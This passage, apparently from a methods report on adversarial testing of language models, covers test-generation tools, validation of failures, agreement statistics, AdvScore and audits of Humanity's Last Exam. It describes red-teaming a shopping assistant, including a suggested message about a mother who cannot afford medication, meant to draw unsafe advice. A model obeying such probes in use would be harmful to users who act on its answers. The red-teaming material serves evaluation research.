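Rastogi and colleagues turned such strategies into requests with blanks. For example, a tester can ask for sentences that begin *The employee gives their best effort but* and end with a slightly negative remark. The generator then writes the variations needed to test the tester's idea.

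Six people from a technology company then tried the tool for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier for bias, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot running on GPT-3. The table shows the sources of the failures they found.

| Average failures per tester | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the tester | 5.6 | 7.3 |
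| Written by the generator in imitation of saved tests | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Written by the generator in response to a request with blanks | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The testers found about 0.8 failures per minute, roughly in the range reported for AdaTest. They also had to find most of their own subjects, and the failures they found covered 26 topics. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the new features increased the number or variety of failures. The testers decided what counted as a failure, and some cases were debatable, such as when the bot named Radiohead as probably the best band.

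Ideas passed both ways between the testers and the generator. Testers began with their own experience, and one wrote arithmetic questions after noticing a children's textbook nearby. Later, the generator's suggestions gave them new ideas to test. One tester saw the bot repeat a question instead of answering it, created a topic for this failure and found more examples while looking for something else.

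Being able to request tests for a hypothesis also made it easy for testers to look only for support. One tester asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but would also have needed neutral and favourable sentences about them to find out whether merely mentioning Mormons affected the classifier. Two others saved the arithmetic questions that the bot got wrong but not those it got right, so their records could show that it sometimes failed at arithmetic, but not how often or on which kinds of problem. A tool could discourage this by saving every result automatically and generating a counterexample with each request.

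### Tools built around chat models

More recent tools divide the work in the same way with chat models. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes a method in which a generator proposes inputs that a developer's written rules for a chat model may not clearly cover. The developer marks each response as correct or incorrect and explains any error. The generator then writes three similar inputs so the developer can see whether the explanation applies beyond the first case.

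Sixteen people used this tool to write rules for moderating comments. They also did a similar task on a simpler page, where they had to invent every test. They had up to ten minutes for each task.

| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the final test set | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of the added tests that the model failed | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Share of 24 predefined categories covered | 58% | 49% |

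The tests were somewhat more varied with the tool, but according to the study this was partly because there were more of them. One participant complained that the examples in each batch seemed similar. Failures were judged against each participant's own policy, with no outside check of the right answer.

In a simulation with four different moderation policies, the tool's suggestions caused a failure under at least one policy 91.7% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a generator told only to make the model fail. The tool is evidently good at finding cases on which reasonable policies differ. These cases help a developer write clearer rules, but they are poor tests of a model's ability because people don't agree on the right answer.

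In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps at several stages of auditing a shopping assistant. The tester chooses a type of customer, a product and a kind of failure to look for, and a language model proposes three messages with a reason for each. One suggestion was to say that the tester's mother couldn't afford her medication and ask which supplements she could take instead. After the conversation, other programs point out possible failures and draft a report, which the tester can edit.

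All 71 testers worked both with and without this help. On average, their success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the help, and each person tried a wider range of approaches. But suggestions could also narrow what testers tried next, and testers often accepted the programs' assessments and reports with little change. The success rate counts both capability failures, such as invented product details, and broken rules, such as revealing private information. It also reflects all the help testers received, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the suggested messages.

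When the same system proposes a test, judges the response and writes the report, a mistake can pass through every stage uncorrected. Testers could record their own verdict before seeing the system's. This would preserve an independent judgement and show how often testers change their verdict after seeing the system's.

### Whether the generator and the target share blind spots

A generator can write a test that it would fail, because writing a question is a different task from answering it. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, the generator began with the answer. AdaTest++ is a clearer example, because the question-answering bot and the generator ran on the same model and testers still found many errors. When asked to prove that the Earth is round, the bot replied that there was no scientific proof. The model could produce the question, and the tester knew enough to recognise that the answer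 was wrong.

The more serious risk is that the generator never proposes certain tests. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that automatic attackers may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. For example, if neither model was trained on much writing in a dialect, the generator may not produce any, and the tester will see no failures involving it.

Research on fully automatic tests gives some indication of the problem. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models create translation tests and judge the results. The tests systematically favoured the model that had made them, so strongly that each model ranked itself first. The bias came partly from the test texts and partly from the judging. Even when the researchers asked for variety, each model wrote in a uniform style that raised its own score. More varied source texts reduced the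 bias but did not remove it.

The effect varies between models. *Silencer* (2025), which also measures how models score on tests they wrote themselves, reports that some models do worse than expected on model-written tests in general. A test therefore isn't necessarily easy for a model just because a model wrote it.

Neither paper covers testers who review each suggestion. These testers can reject easy or repetitive drafts and correct wrong answers, which should reduce the bias, but they can't select a test that the generator never wrote. Both recent tools used Gemini models as generator and target, so their results don't show whether another developer's generator would have found different failures.

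An organiser can check whether a generator misses some types of failure by giving the same topics to a second generator from a different developer and sorting the validated failures from both by type. Any type that appears only with the second generator is one the first missed. Even if there are no such types, the two may share gaps, since developers train their models on much of the same public text.

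Comparing the suggestions with unaided testing is harder because finding failures unaided takes so long. At the rates Bartolo and colleagues reported, spending 4 of the 40 hours on unaided work would yield about three validated failures, too few to assess their variety. It takes less time to have testers write down their own ideas before they see any suggestions, and then ask the generator for variations on them. The organiser can compare the testers' ideas with the topics the generator produces by itself to see which ideas it would have missed.

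## Checking that the failure is the model's

When a model's answer differs from the tester's, the tester may be wrong. The answer key may be incorrect, or the question may have two defensible answers. The model may also have made a random slip on a question it normally gets right. With free-form answers, the grader may have marked a correct response as wrong.

Writing against a model concentrates these faults among the apparent failures. Suppose testers write 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. Nearly all of those 50 will count as failures, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. If the model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, it makes 95 real mistakes, so bad keys account for 50 of the 145 apparent failures, or 34%. If a better model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, it makes only 19 real mistakes, and bad keys account for 50 of 69 apparent failures, or 72%,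 even though the testers were just as careful. This may partly explain why checkers rejected a larger share of the apparent failures in Adversarial NLI once the target model improved.

### A procedure for checking

1. Collect independent answers. Several people answer the question without seeing the key, the model's answer or one another's answers. Someone who sees the key first only has to decide whether it is plausible, and many wrong keys are plausible.
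2. Apply an agreement threshold chosen in advance, such as four people out of five giving the tester's answer.
3. Measure a human baseline. New people with suitable knowledge take the surviving questions as a test.
4. Adjudicate the disputes. An expert reads the reasons on each side, looks up sources, and then keeps, corrects or sets aside the question.
5. Run the model several more times on the final wording.

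The baseline needs new people because the original checkers' votes decided which questions survived. If a question survives only when at least four of five checkers give the tester's answer, those checkers score at least 80% on the finished test however hard it is. The new people also need to know the subject, because if crowdworkers fail a question about hummingbird tendons, that doesn't show whether the question is fair.

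Rerunning the model is usually the cheapest step, so an organiser who pays specialists can do it first and send them only the failures that recur. If the specialists reword a question, the organiser can rerun the model on the new wording.

Checking some of the inputs that the model got right also helps, because a wrong answer can match a wrong key. If organisers re-examine only the failures, their corrections will nearly always raise the model's score. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models answer questions when the accompanying text is misleading, avoided this problem by choosing 150 of its 959 items for review without looking at any model's responses. The reviewers passed 149. But they assumed that the source facts were correct, so their review confirms only that the items followed the intended design, not that the keys are right.

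### Fleiss' kappa

Some agreement between checkers is due to chance. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of raters exceeds chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs who agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if raters picked labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

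In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts sorted 85 exam questions by the kind of thinking each requires. All three agreed on 11 questions, only two agreed on 57, and all three differed on 17. When only two raters agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so P, the proportion of matching pairs, is (11 + 57/3)/85, or 35%. The paper reports a kappa of 0.117, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27%. The experts therefore agreed only a little more often than chance would predict, even though 80% of the questions had a majority label.

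Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most items, if one label is very common. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 questions as faulty, but never the same ones. They agree on 90 questions, but their expected agreement by chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. That fairly reflects their ability to find faulty questions, but it doesn't show that they both accepted 90 of them. The medical study found the same pattern for several rare flaws. Organisers should report raw agreement beside kappa.

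### Majority or four out of five

Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of judgements, so organisers need a separate rule to decide which questions to keep. Many projects use a simple majority, as in DynaSent, where three of five crowdworkers had to agree. The table shows how often a question would pass that rule and a stricter one, assuming that the five checkers judge independently.

| Share of suitable people who would give the tester's answer | Passes with three of five | Passes with four of five |
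|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% |

A majority rule lets through half of the questions on which people are evenly divided. Requiring four of five checkers to agree removes most of those, but it also discards about a quarter of the questions on which 80% of people would agree. The stricter rule would have discarded DynaSent's *This concept is really cool in name only*, which only three of five checkers labelled negative, although few careful readers would call it positive.

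The discarded questions probably include a good deal of irony, unusual wording and specialist knowledge, which are also likely to trouble a model. Dropping them can make both people and models look better than they are. Some disputes also reflect real differences between groups of speakers, and a dataset that leaves them out is a poor test of how a model handles those differences.

Organisers can avoid much of this loss by publishing disputed items separately, with their votes, and reporting the validated model error rate under both thresholds. If the rate is much lower under the stricter threshold, many of the failures depend on debatable answers. Asking five more people about each three-to-two split would also keep some good questions in the set, with modest extra work.

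Voting works less well for specialist questions, because one person may know something that the others don't. Humanity's Last Exam describes reviews in which a single expert found a decades-old paper, or recognised a basic concept, that was needed to confirm the answer. In such cases an adjudicator should weigh the reasons instead of counting votes.

### Repeated runs

A tester who tries many wordings will eventually catch a random failure. If the model fails at random 5% of the time, a tester who tries 20 harmless variants of one question has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one failure. A report that mentioned only the failing variant would be misleading.

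The remedy is to rerun the failing variant without counting the original failure, which the tester selected because it was a failure. The table shows how often a variant would pass each of two possible rules.

| Model's true failure rate on the variant | At least 3 of 5 reruns fail | At least 5 of 10 reruns fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
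| 80% | 94% | 99% |

Five reruns are enough to distinguish a failure that occurs 5% of the time from one that occurs most of the time. Ten are better if an organiser intends to publish the failure as an example. Moderately unreliable behaviour takes far more runs to detect. To distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 5% one, a tester could run the variant 50 times and look for at least six failures. The chance of seeing that many is about 95% if the true rate is 20%, and about 4% if it is 5%.

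Each rerun should start a new conversation with the same settings. If those settings remove the randomness from the model's output, five identical wrong answers count as one observation, and the tester needs new rewordings instead of more reruns. Rewordings also show how general a failure is. If the model fails on every rerun of one of 20 wordings and succeeds on the others, the failure is stable but depends on the wording, so the tester should report all 20 results.

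Occasional slips still matter to anyone who relies on a model. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary questions could do the tasks, but not reliably. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries at a family of related questions was enough, but they were not fully consistent.

### Grading free-form answers

A program that compares text exactly will reject *0.5* when the answer key has *1/2*. Phan and colleagues warned their reviewers that exact matching sometimes marks correct answers as wrong. For the published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge the answers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the judge extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the key, allowing a small margin on numerical problems. The organisers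 told it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

That restriction keeps the judge from replacing the key with its own mistakes, but it also prevents the judge from catching a wrong key. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, cautions that results on borderline answers can change with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, so the published method should state both.

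Testers can reduce such disputes by deciding on units, rounding and acceptable alternatives before they see any model's response. Two people can then grade a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the automatic judge decided. The sample should include answers that the judge accepted, because it can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones.

Graders should also record "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the main score on Humanity's Last Exam, like the scores on most tests, gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. A model that abstains hasn't answered the question, but it hasn't shown a false belief, and a developer would need a different fix for an abstention than for a wrong answer.

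### AdvScore: hard for models, answerable by people

Even a sound question is of limited use for adversarial testing if people find it as hard as models do. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, published in 2025, proposed a measure called AdvScore that compares the two. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The two-parameter formula is:

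p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

- p is the chance that a particular person or model answers a particular question correctly.
- β (beta) is the skill of that person or model.
- θ (theta) is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as skill.
- γ (gamma) is the question's discriminability, or how steeply the chance of success rises with skill.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718...

When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A program estimates β, θ and γ from a record of who answered which questions correctly. An ambiguous question such as *What is a capital of Georgia?* should have a γ near zero, because skill doesn't help people guess whether the writer meant the American state or the country.

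The score for each question is then:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ (mu) is a typical skilled person's chance of success minus a typical skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average for their own group. The penalty δ (delta) is larger when the predicted chances vary more among the most skilled people. The bonus κ, which is unrelated to Fleiss' kappa, increases with discriminability. Sung and colleagues define κ through the area under a curve, but with this formula the area equals γ, so κ is 1 − e^(−γ).

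Suppose the typical skilled person has a skill of 1, the typical skilled model has a skill of 0.5, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. Suppose also that δ is 0.08 for a clear question and about 0 for an ambiguous one.

| Case | Person's chance | Model's chance | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question (γ = 1.5) | 68% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Ambiguous question (γ = 0.1) | 51% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Clear question, but the model's skill rises to 1.5 | 68% | 82% | −0.23 |

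The last row has the same question as the first, but its score is negative because the model is better. The ambiguous question scores close to zero because the gap between person and model almost disappears. Sung and colleagues intended δ to penalise ambiguity, but it has little effect here because the formula predicts about 50% for every expert when γ is near zero.

They calculated AdvScore for four datasets, averaging over the questions in each:

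| Dataset | Contents | μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions that people wrote against models | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | The Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions that combine two facts | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

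For the team's own dataset, AdvQA, skilled trivia writers produced 399 questions while watching several models respond. An expert editor then revised and filtered the questions. Eight teams of trivia experts competed against models on the remaining questions and flagged faulty ones, which left 182. One question asked for the president of the country that the second letter of *BRICS* stands for. People answered *Putin*, but GPT-4 named only the country, *Russia*.

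Bamboogle's designers meant it to be hard for models, but models outperformed people on it. On a question about who directed the highest-grossing film, GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron, while the human response that Sung and colleagues quote was *No idea*. The people in the Bamboogle comparison were crowdworkers, whereas AdvQA's human data also included trivia experts. Film buffs might well have reversed the result on that question. An AdvScore therefore depends on who took the test as well as on the questions, so it's safest to compare datasets that the same people have answered.

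The score also depends on how recent the models are. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four against the models of 2020, but its score had fallen sharply by 2024, and the scores for Bamboogle and FM2 have been negative since 2022. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so AdvQA's score of 0.31 doesn't show that it still favours people over the models of late 2026. Researchers can check this by adding newer models' answers, without recruiting the human participants again.

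### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a large-scale example of how filtering concentrates errors. Only about 19% of attempted questions got past the models and went on to human review. If these included every question with a wrong answer key, an error rate of 3% among the attempts would have become about 16% among the questions reviewed.

That review was not designed to catch every error. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to spend three to five minutes on each question and did not require them to solve long ones. The organisers later acknowledged that reviewers concentrated on whether questions followed the guidelines and were not expected to verify each solution in full.

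Before release, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. Organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. The audit revealed common problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam. After a second audit of 200 new questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public exam's answers, a rate they consider normal for well-known tests.

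FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the disagreement rate at about 18%. That figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how each counted disputes.

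The organisers also argue that outside reviewers misunderstood some questions. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so reviewers shouldn't expect to find that answer stated in the literature. Other questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders have difficulty verifying. The point about multiple choice is reasonable, but the point about experiments also counts against these questions. If other experts can't confirm an answer, a model's failure to give it is weak evidence about the model.

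Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, they closely reviewed 99 multi-step questions and found that the official answer to 16 was wrong or physically impossible. They also dropped some questions because more than one answer was defensible. One of these, on how long a material survives repeated stress, required the solver to assume a maximum number of cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

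The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Two teams independently proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable. In the end, 668 questions passed unchanged, the researchers revised 1,143, and they could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the explanation, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys.

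The corrections substantially changed models' scores on the text-only questions. The right-hand columns cover only questions where the researchers changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
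| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Many of the apparent failures on the changed questions were therefore faults in the exam. But some of the gain could be circular, because the researchers consulted models' answers and the repairs models proposed while making the corrections. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's overall gain of 8.2 points was in line with the other models' gains.

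Some of the corrections are debatable. One question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept the drafts if the two models were identical. The answer key originally had "slightly less than always", because computer chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to "always", which is right in theory, but an engineer who had measured the effect could defend the original answer.

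Their results also suggest where to look for errors in the answer key. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong. An organiser who can't recheck every question could start with those where several models confidently give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, then add a random sample of the rest.

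Dropping the 689 unsettled questions would tilt the exam further towards mathematics, which already supplies 41% of the original exam. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, reviewers considered over 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and biology valid, but they were unsure about roughly two thirds to three quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities. Zhai and colleagues instead published the unsettled questions separately, with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

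The exam's organisers checked each error that readers reported, consulting the question's author where appropriate, and corrections continue in HLE-Rolling. Anyone who reports a score now needs to say which version the model took, because corrections alone can change a score as much as a new model does.

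## Inferring what the model cannot do

A validated failure shows that a model got one input wrong. A claim about an ability goes further because it predicts how the model will do on new inputs. To support such a claim, a tester can sort the failures by type, write new items for the type that looks weakest, and test whether a little extra training removes the problem.

### Sorting the failures

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) classifies 3,200 of the validated failures that Nie and colleagues collected. A linguist spent several hundred hours recording every kind of reasoning a person would need to label each pair correctly. The table shows the share of pairs that needed each main type of reasoning. Many pairs needed more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column shows the average probability, across all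 three rounds, that the third round's target model gave to the right label.

| Type | What it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Probability of right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility, what contains what | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 0.45 |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, word meanings, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 0.44 |
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.52 |
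| Tricky | Wordplay, word order, implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 0.45 |
| Reference | Whom or what a word refers to, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 0.41 |

Reasoning was the most common type in every round. Basic inferences became more common, with sharp rises in negation and in inferences from word meanings. The share involving numbers fell by half.

Much of the gap in the last column between numbers, which look easiest, and reference, which looks hardest, comes from when the pairs were written. The model had trained on inputs from the first two rounds, which supplied most of the numerical pairs, and it did far better on those rounds than on the third, which testers had written against it. Within the third round, numbers were the hardest type, with an average probability of 0.20, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for the others. If the three rounds count equally, all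 five types average between 0.45 and 0.47. The annotation therefore gives little reason to think that any one of these broad types was a particular weakness of this model.

The finer categories within the reasoning type are more informative. The model did best on pairs that required judging that something was likely, worse on pairs that required outside facts, and worst on pairs the linguist considered debatable, many of which contained opinions. Debatable pairs were three times as common in the third round as in the first, so some of the pairs that remained hard for the model were also hard for people to judge.

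A second linguist tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about the main types and 75% about the finer ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance rate of 50%, but chance agreement is higher for rare tags. If two people each applied a tag to a random 10% of pairs, they would agree on about 82%, mostly by leaving the tag off. The main types are therefore more reliable than the finer ones.

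### What testers chose to try

The number of failures of a given type depends on both how often testers tried that type and how often the model got it wrong. Suppose testers write 1,000 questions about dates, of which the model misses 5%, and 50 questions with idioms, of which it misses 40%. The collection will contain 50 failures on dates and only 20 on idioms, although the model is much worse at handling idioms.

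The choice of passages also affects how often failures involve numbers. Among the annotated failures, 39.7% of the pairs based on Wikipedia passages involved numbers, compared with 3.5% of those based on fiction. The drop in the third round is therefore probably due more to its new passages than to any improvement in how the model handles numbers.

Organisers can separate attempts from failures if they save both. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues did this in a randomised experiment, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model to fool. The table shows how many questions began with each word in three sets of 1,130.

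| First word | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |

Testers trying to fool BERT asked fewer *when* questions than people writing ordinary questions did, perhaps because they noticed that BERT was good at dates. Their *when* questions were also less likely to succeed. Comparing the last two columns suggests that a *what* question was roughly two and a half times as likely to fool BERT as a *when* question. This estimate requires a record of the unsuccessful questions as well as the successful ones.

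### Many failures from few testers

Suppose five testers each find 40 validated failures, and 60 of the 200 involve negation. The 200 failures are not independent, because a tester who finds a trick that works will probably use it again. The within-tester correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much more alike one tester's failures are than failures from different testers. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if each tester finds only one type. With *n* failures in total and *m* from each tester, the collection carries about as much information as this number of independent failures:

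n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the result is 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or 200 / 8.8, which is about 23. The divisor, 8.8, is called the design effect.

If the 200 failures were independent, the share involving negation would be 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. With the equivalent of 23 independent failures, the margin is about 19 points. Collecting more failures from the same five people hardly helps. If each found 80, the 400 would be worth about 24 independent ones, and however many more they found, the equivalent would never exceed 25. Forty testers who found five failures each would supply the equivalent of 111. The value of 0.2 for ρ is only an illustration, so organisers should estimate ρ from their own records, though the estimate will be rough if they have only five testers.

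Ordinary test sets have a similar problem when several questions concern the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score, which indicates how far the score might be off by chance, was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. His method also works for failures that share a tester or a starting text, if an analyst treats each tester or text as a cluster. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating such corrections, notes that researchers have mostly reported evaluation scores without any error bars.

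### A follow-up test

Sorting can suggest a weakness, but the same failures can't also confirm it, because testers selected them for being failures. Confirmation requires new items:

1. State the suspected weakness precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong.
2. Ask people who did not find the original failures to write new items that test it, without seeing the model's answers.
3. Give each item an easy control on the same subject and in the same format, but without the suspected difficulty.
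4. Have other people confirm the answers.
5. Run the model on all the items and controls, and count the successes as well as the failures.

Williams and colleagues analysed one failure involving a passage about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The tester wrote *Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old*, which was true in 2019, but the model chose *contradiction*. It may have subtracted wrongly, not known the year, missed that two films shared a title, or assumed that nothing can have two ages. To test the first possibility, a writer could describe one film at a time, give its release date and the current year, and make a claim about its age. The control would state the age outright.

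Suppose the model fails on 30 of 100 such items and 4 of the 100 controls. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 40% for the items and 2% to 10% for the controls. This is good evidence that the model has trouble calculating ages. If it had failed on 28 controls instead of 4, the subtraction would probably not be the problem. The 30% failure rate applies only to items like these. How often the error occurs in actual use also depends on how often users ask about ages.

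The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable for small follow-up tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred items, and one of its examples is a published test with only 20. If a model passes all 20 items in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true failure rate were certainly 0%. But a model that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

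Writing more questions improves the precision of a score more than repeating the same ones. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Collecting four answers to each question instead of one then halves the variance (the square of the standard error). More repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds, while using four times as many questions would reduce it by three quarters. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the results less precise.

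The 2026 study of riddles with the trick removed comes close to a follow-up test of this kind, but it had only 30 edited riddles. Each model answered each riddle ten times. In the worst case, if those ten answers were always all right or all wrong, a model's 300 answers would give no more information than 30 independent ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 34.6% would then have a margin of error of about 17 points, which is too wide to rank it below GPT-5.4, at 43.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%, and its lead over either model is much too large to be due to chance.

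A model that fails 30%, or even 65%, of the time may still be able to do the task. It may do better with different settings, as GPT-5 did on garden-path sentences when it reasoned for longer. A careful researcher therefore reports the failure rate, the kind of item and the settings, and says "cannot" only if the model still fails with more time, clearer instructions and several attempts.

### Why collected failures rank models unfairly

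Organisers often turn the failures they collect into a benchmark and use it to compare models, which puts the target model at a disadvantage. Suppose testers write 1,000 items and keep only the 200 that model A gets wrong. Model B also gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 100 of those are among A's failures. Model C is weaker and gets 300 wrong, of which 60 are among A's failures.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Score on the 200 kept |
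|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

A and B are equally able, but A scores zero because of how the organisers chose the items. C, the worst of the three, ranks first because its errors overlap least with A's.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that benchmarks built from a target model's failures reward developers for building models that differ from the target model without being better. A developer could avoid the target model's training data on purpose so that the new model would make different mistakes. They add that keeping only failures removes examples of what the target model does well, so a new model could lose one of those skills without losing any points. They would rather improve ordinary test sets by making them broader, better checked, and larger or harder.

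That alternative is expensive. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. By their optimistic estimate, a test with 500,000 examples and ten labels for each would cost over $1 million. The appeal of difficult items is that far fewer are needed to tell strong models apart, provided the way they were selected hasn't distorted the comparison.

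Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the distortion in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), mainly using a program instead of human testers. The program trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of a dataset and discarded the examples that most of the classifiers labelled correctly. The researchers repeated this with 18 BERT-era models on four datasets, then tested all 18 on each set of remaining examples.

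Stronger filtering models left harder examples. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest filtering model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. A pretrained model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the researchers also used it as the filter. The filtered data also contained a higher share of examples on which the original labellers had disagreed.

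Some of the instability may be noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. But noise alone would move a model up about as often as down, so it can't explain why models consistently did worse on their own filtered sets.

There is less evidence on items written by people. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the 18 models scored near chance, but RoBERTa, which testers had written those rounds to fool, scored much lower. Stronger models still tended to beat weaker ones. Only two of the models had been targets for human testers, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They recommend testing many models and never judging a collection's difficulty by the score of the model that testers wrote it to fool.

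Bowman and Dahl single out Dynabench as an example of the approach they criticise. Kiela and colleagues, who built it, had considered several of the same objections. They accept that a collection may depend too heavily on the model it targets, and propose targeting several models with different designs at once. They would also combine adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, to restore the skills that selection removes and to measure both typical and worst-case performance. They concede that no current group of models can stand in for future ones. They argue that a group of good models should be close enough to the right boundaries between answers to be a reasonable substitute, but admit that nothing guarantees this.

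Using several target models makes a collection less dependent on any one model, but it doesn't make the comparison fair to the targets. If organisers keep only the items that both model A and model B fail, both score zero, which favours every other model. It is fairer to collect the same number of failures against each model and score each model only on the items written against the others.

The problem also affects recent tests, such as Arnal and colleagues' comparison of six larger models on business questions written against Claude Haiku 4.5. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that any larger model trained similarly to Haiku would be at a disadvantage. The failures can still show what kinds of question these models get wrong, but small differences between the scores are weak evidence about which model is best.

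Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial competitions, in which organisers measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. The organisers could give testers equal time with each system and compare the time per validated failure. This design would not force any model to score zero, and a model's result would improve only if valid failures became harder to find.

### Whether a little training removes the problem

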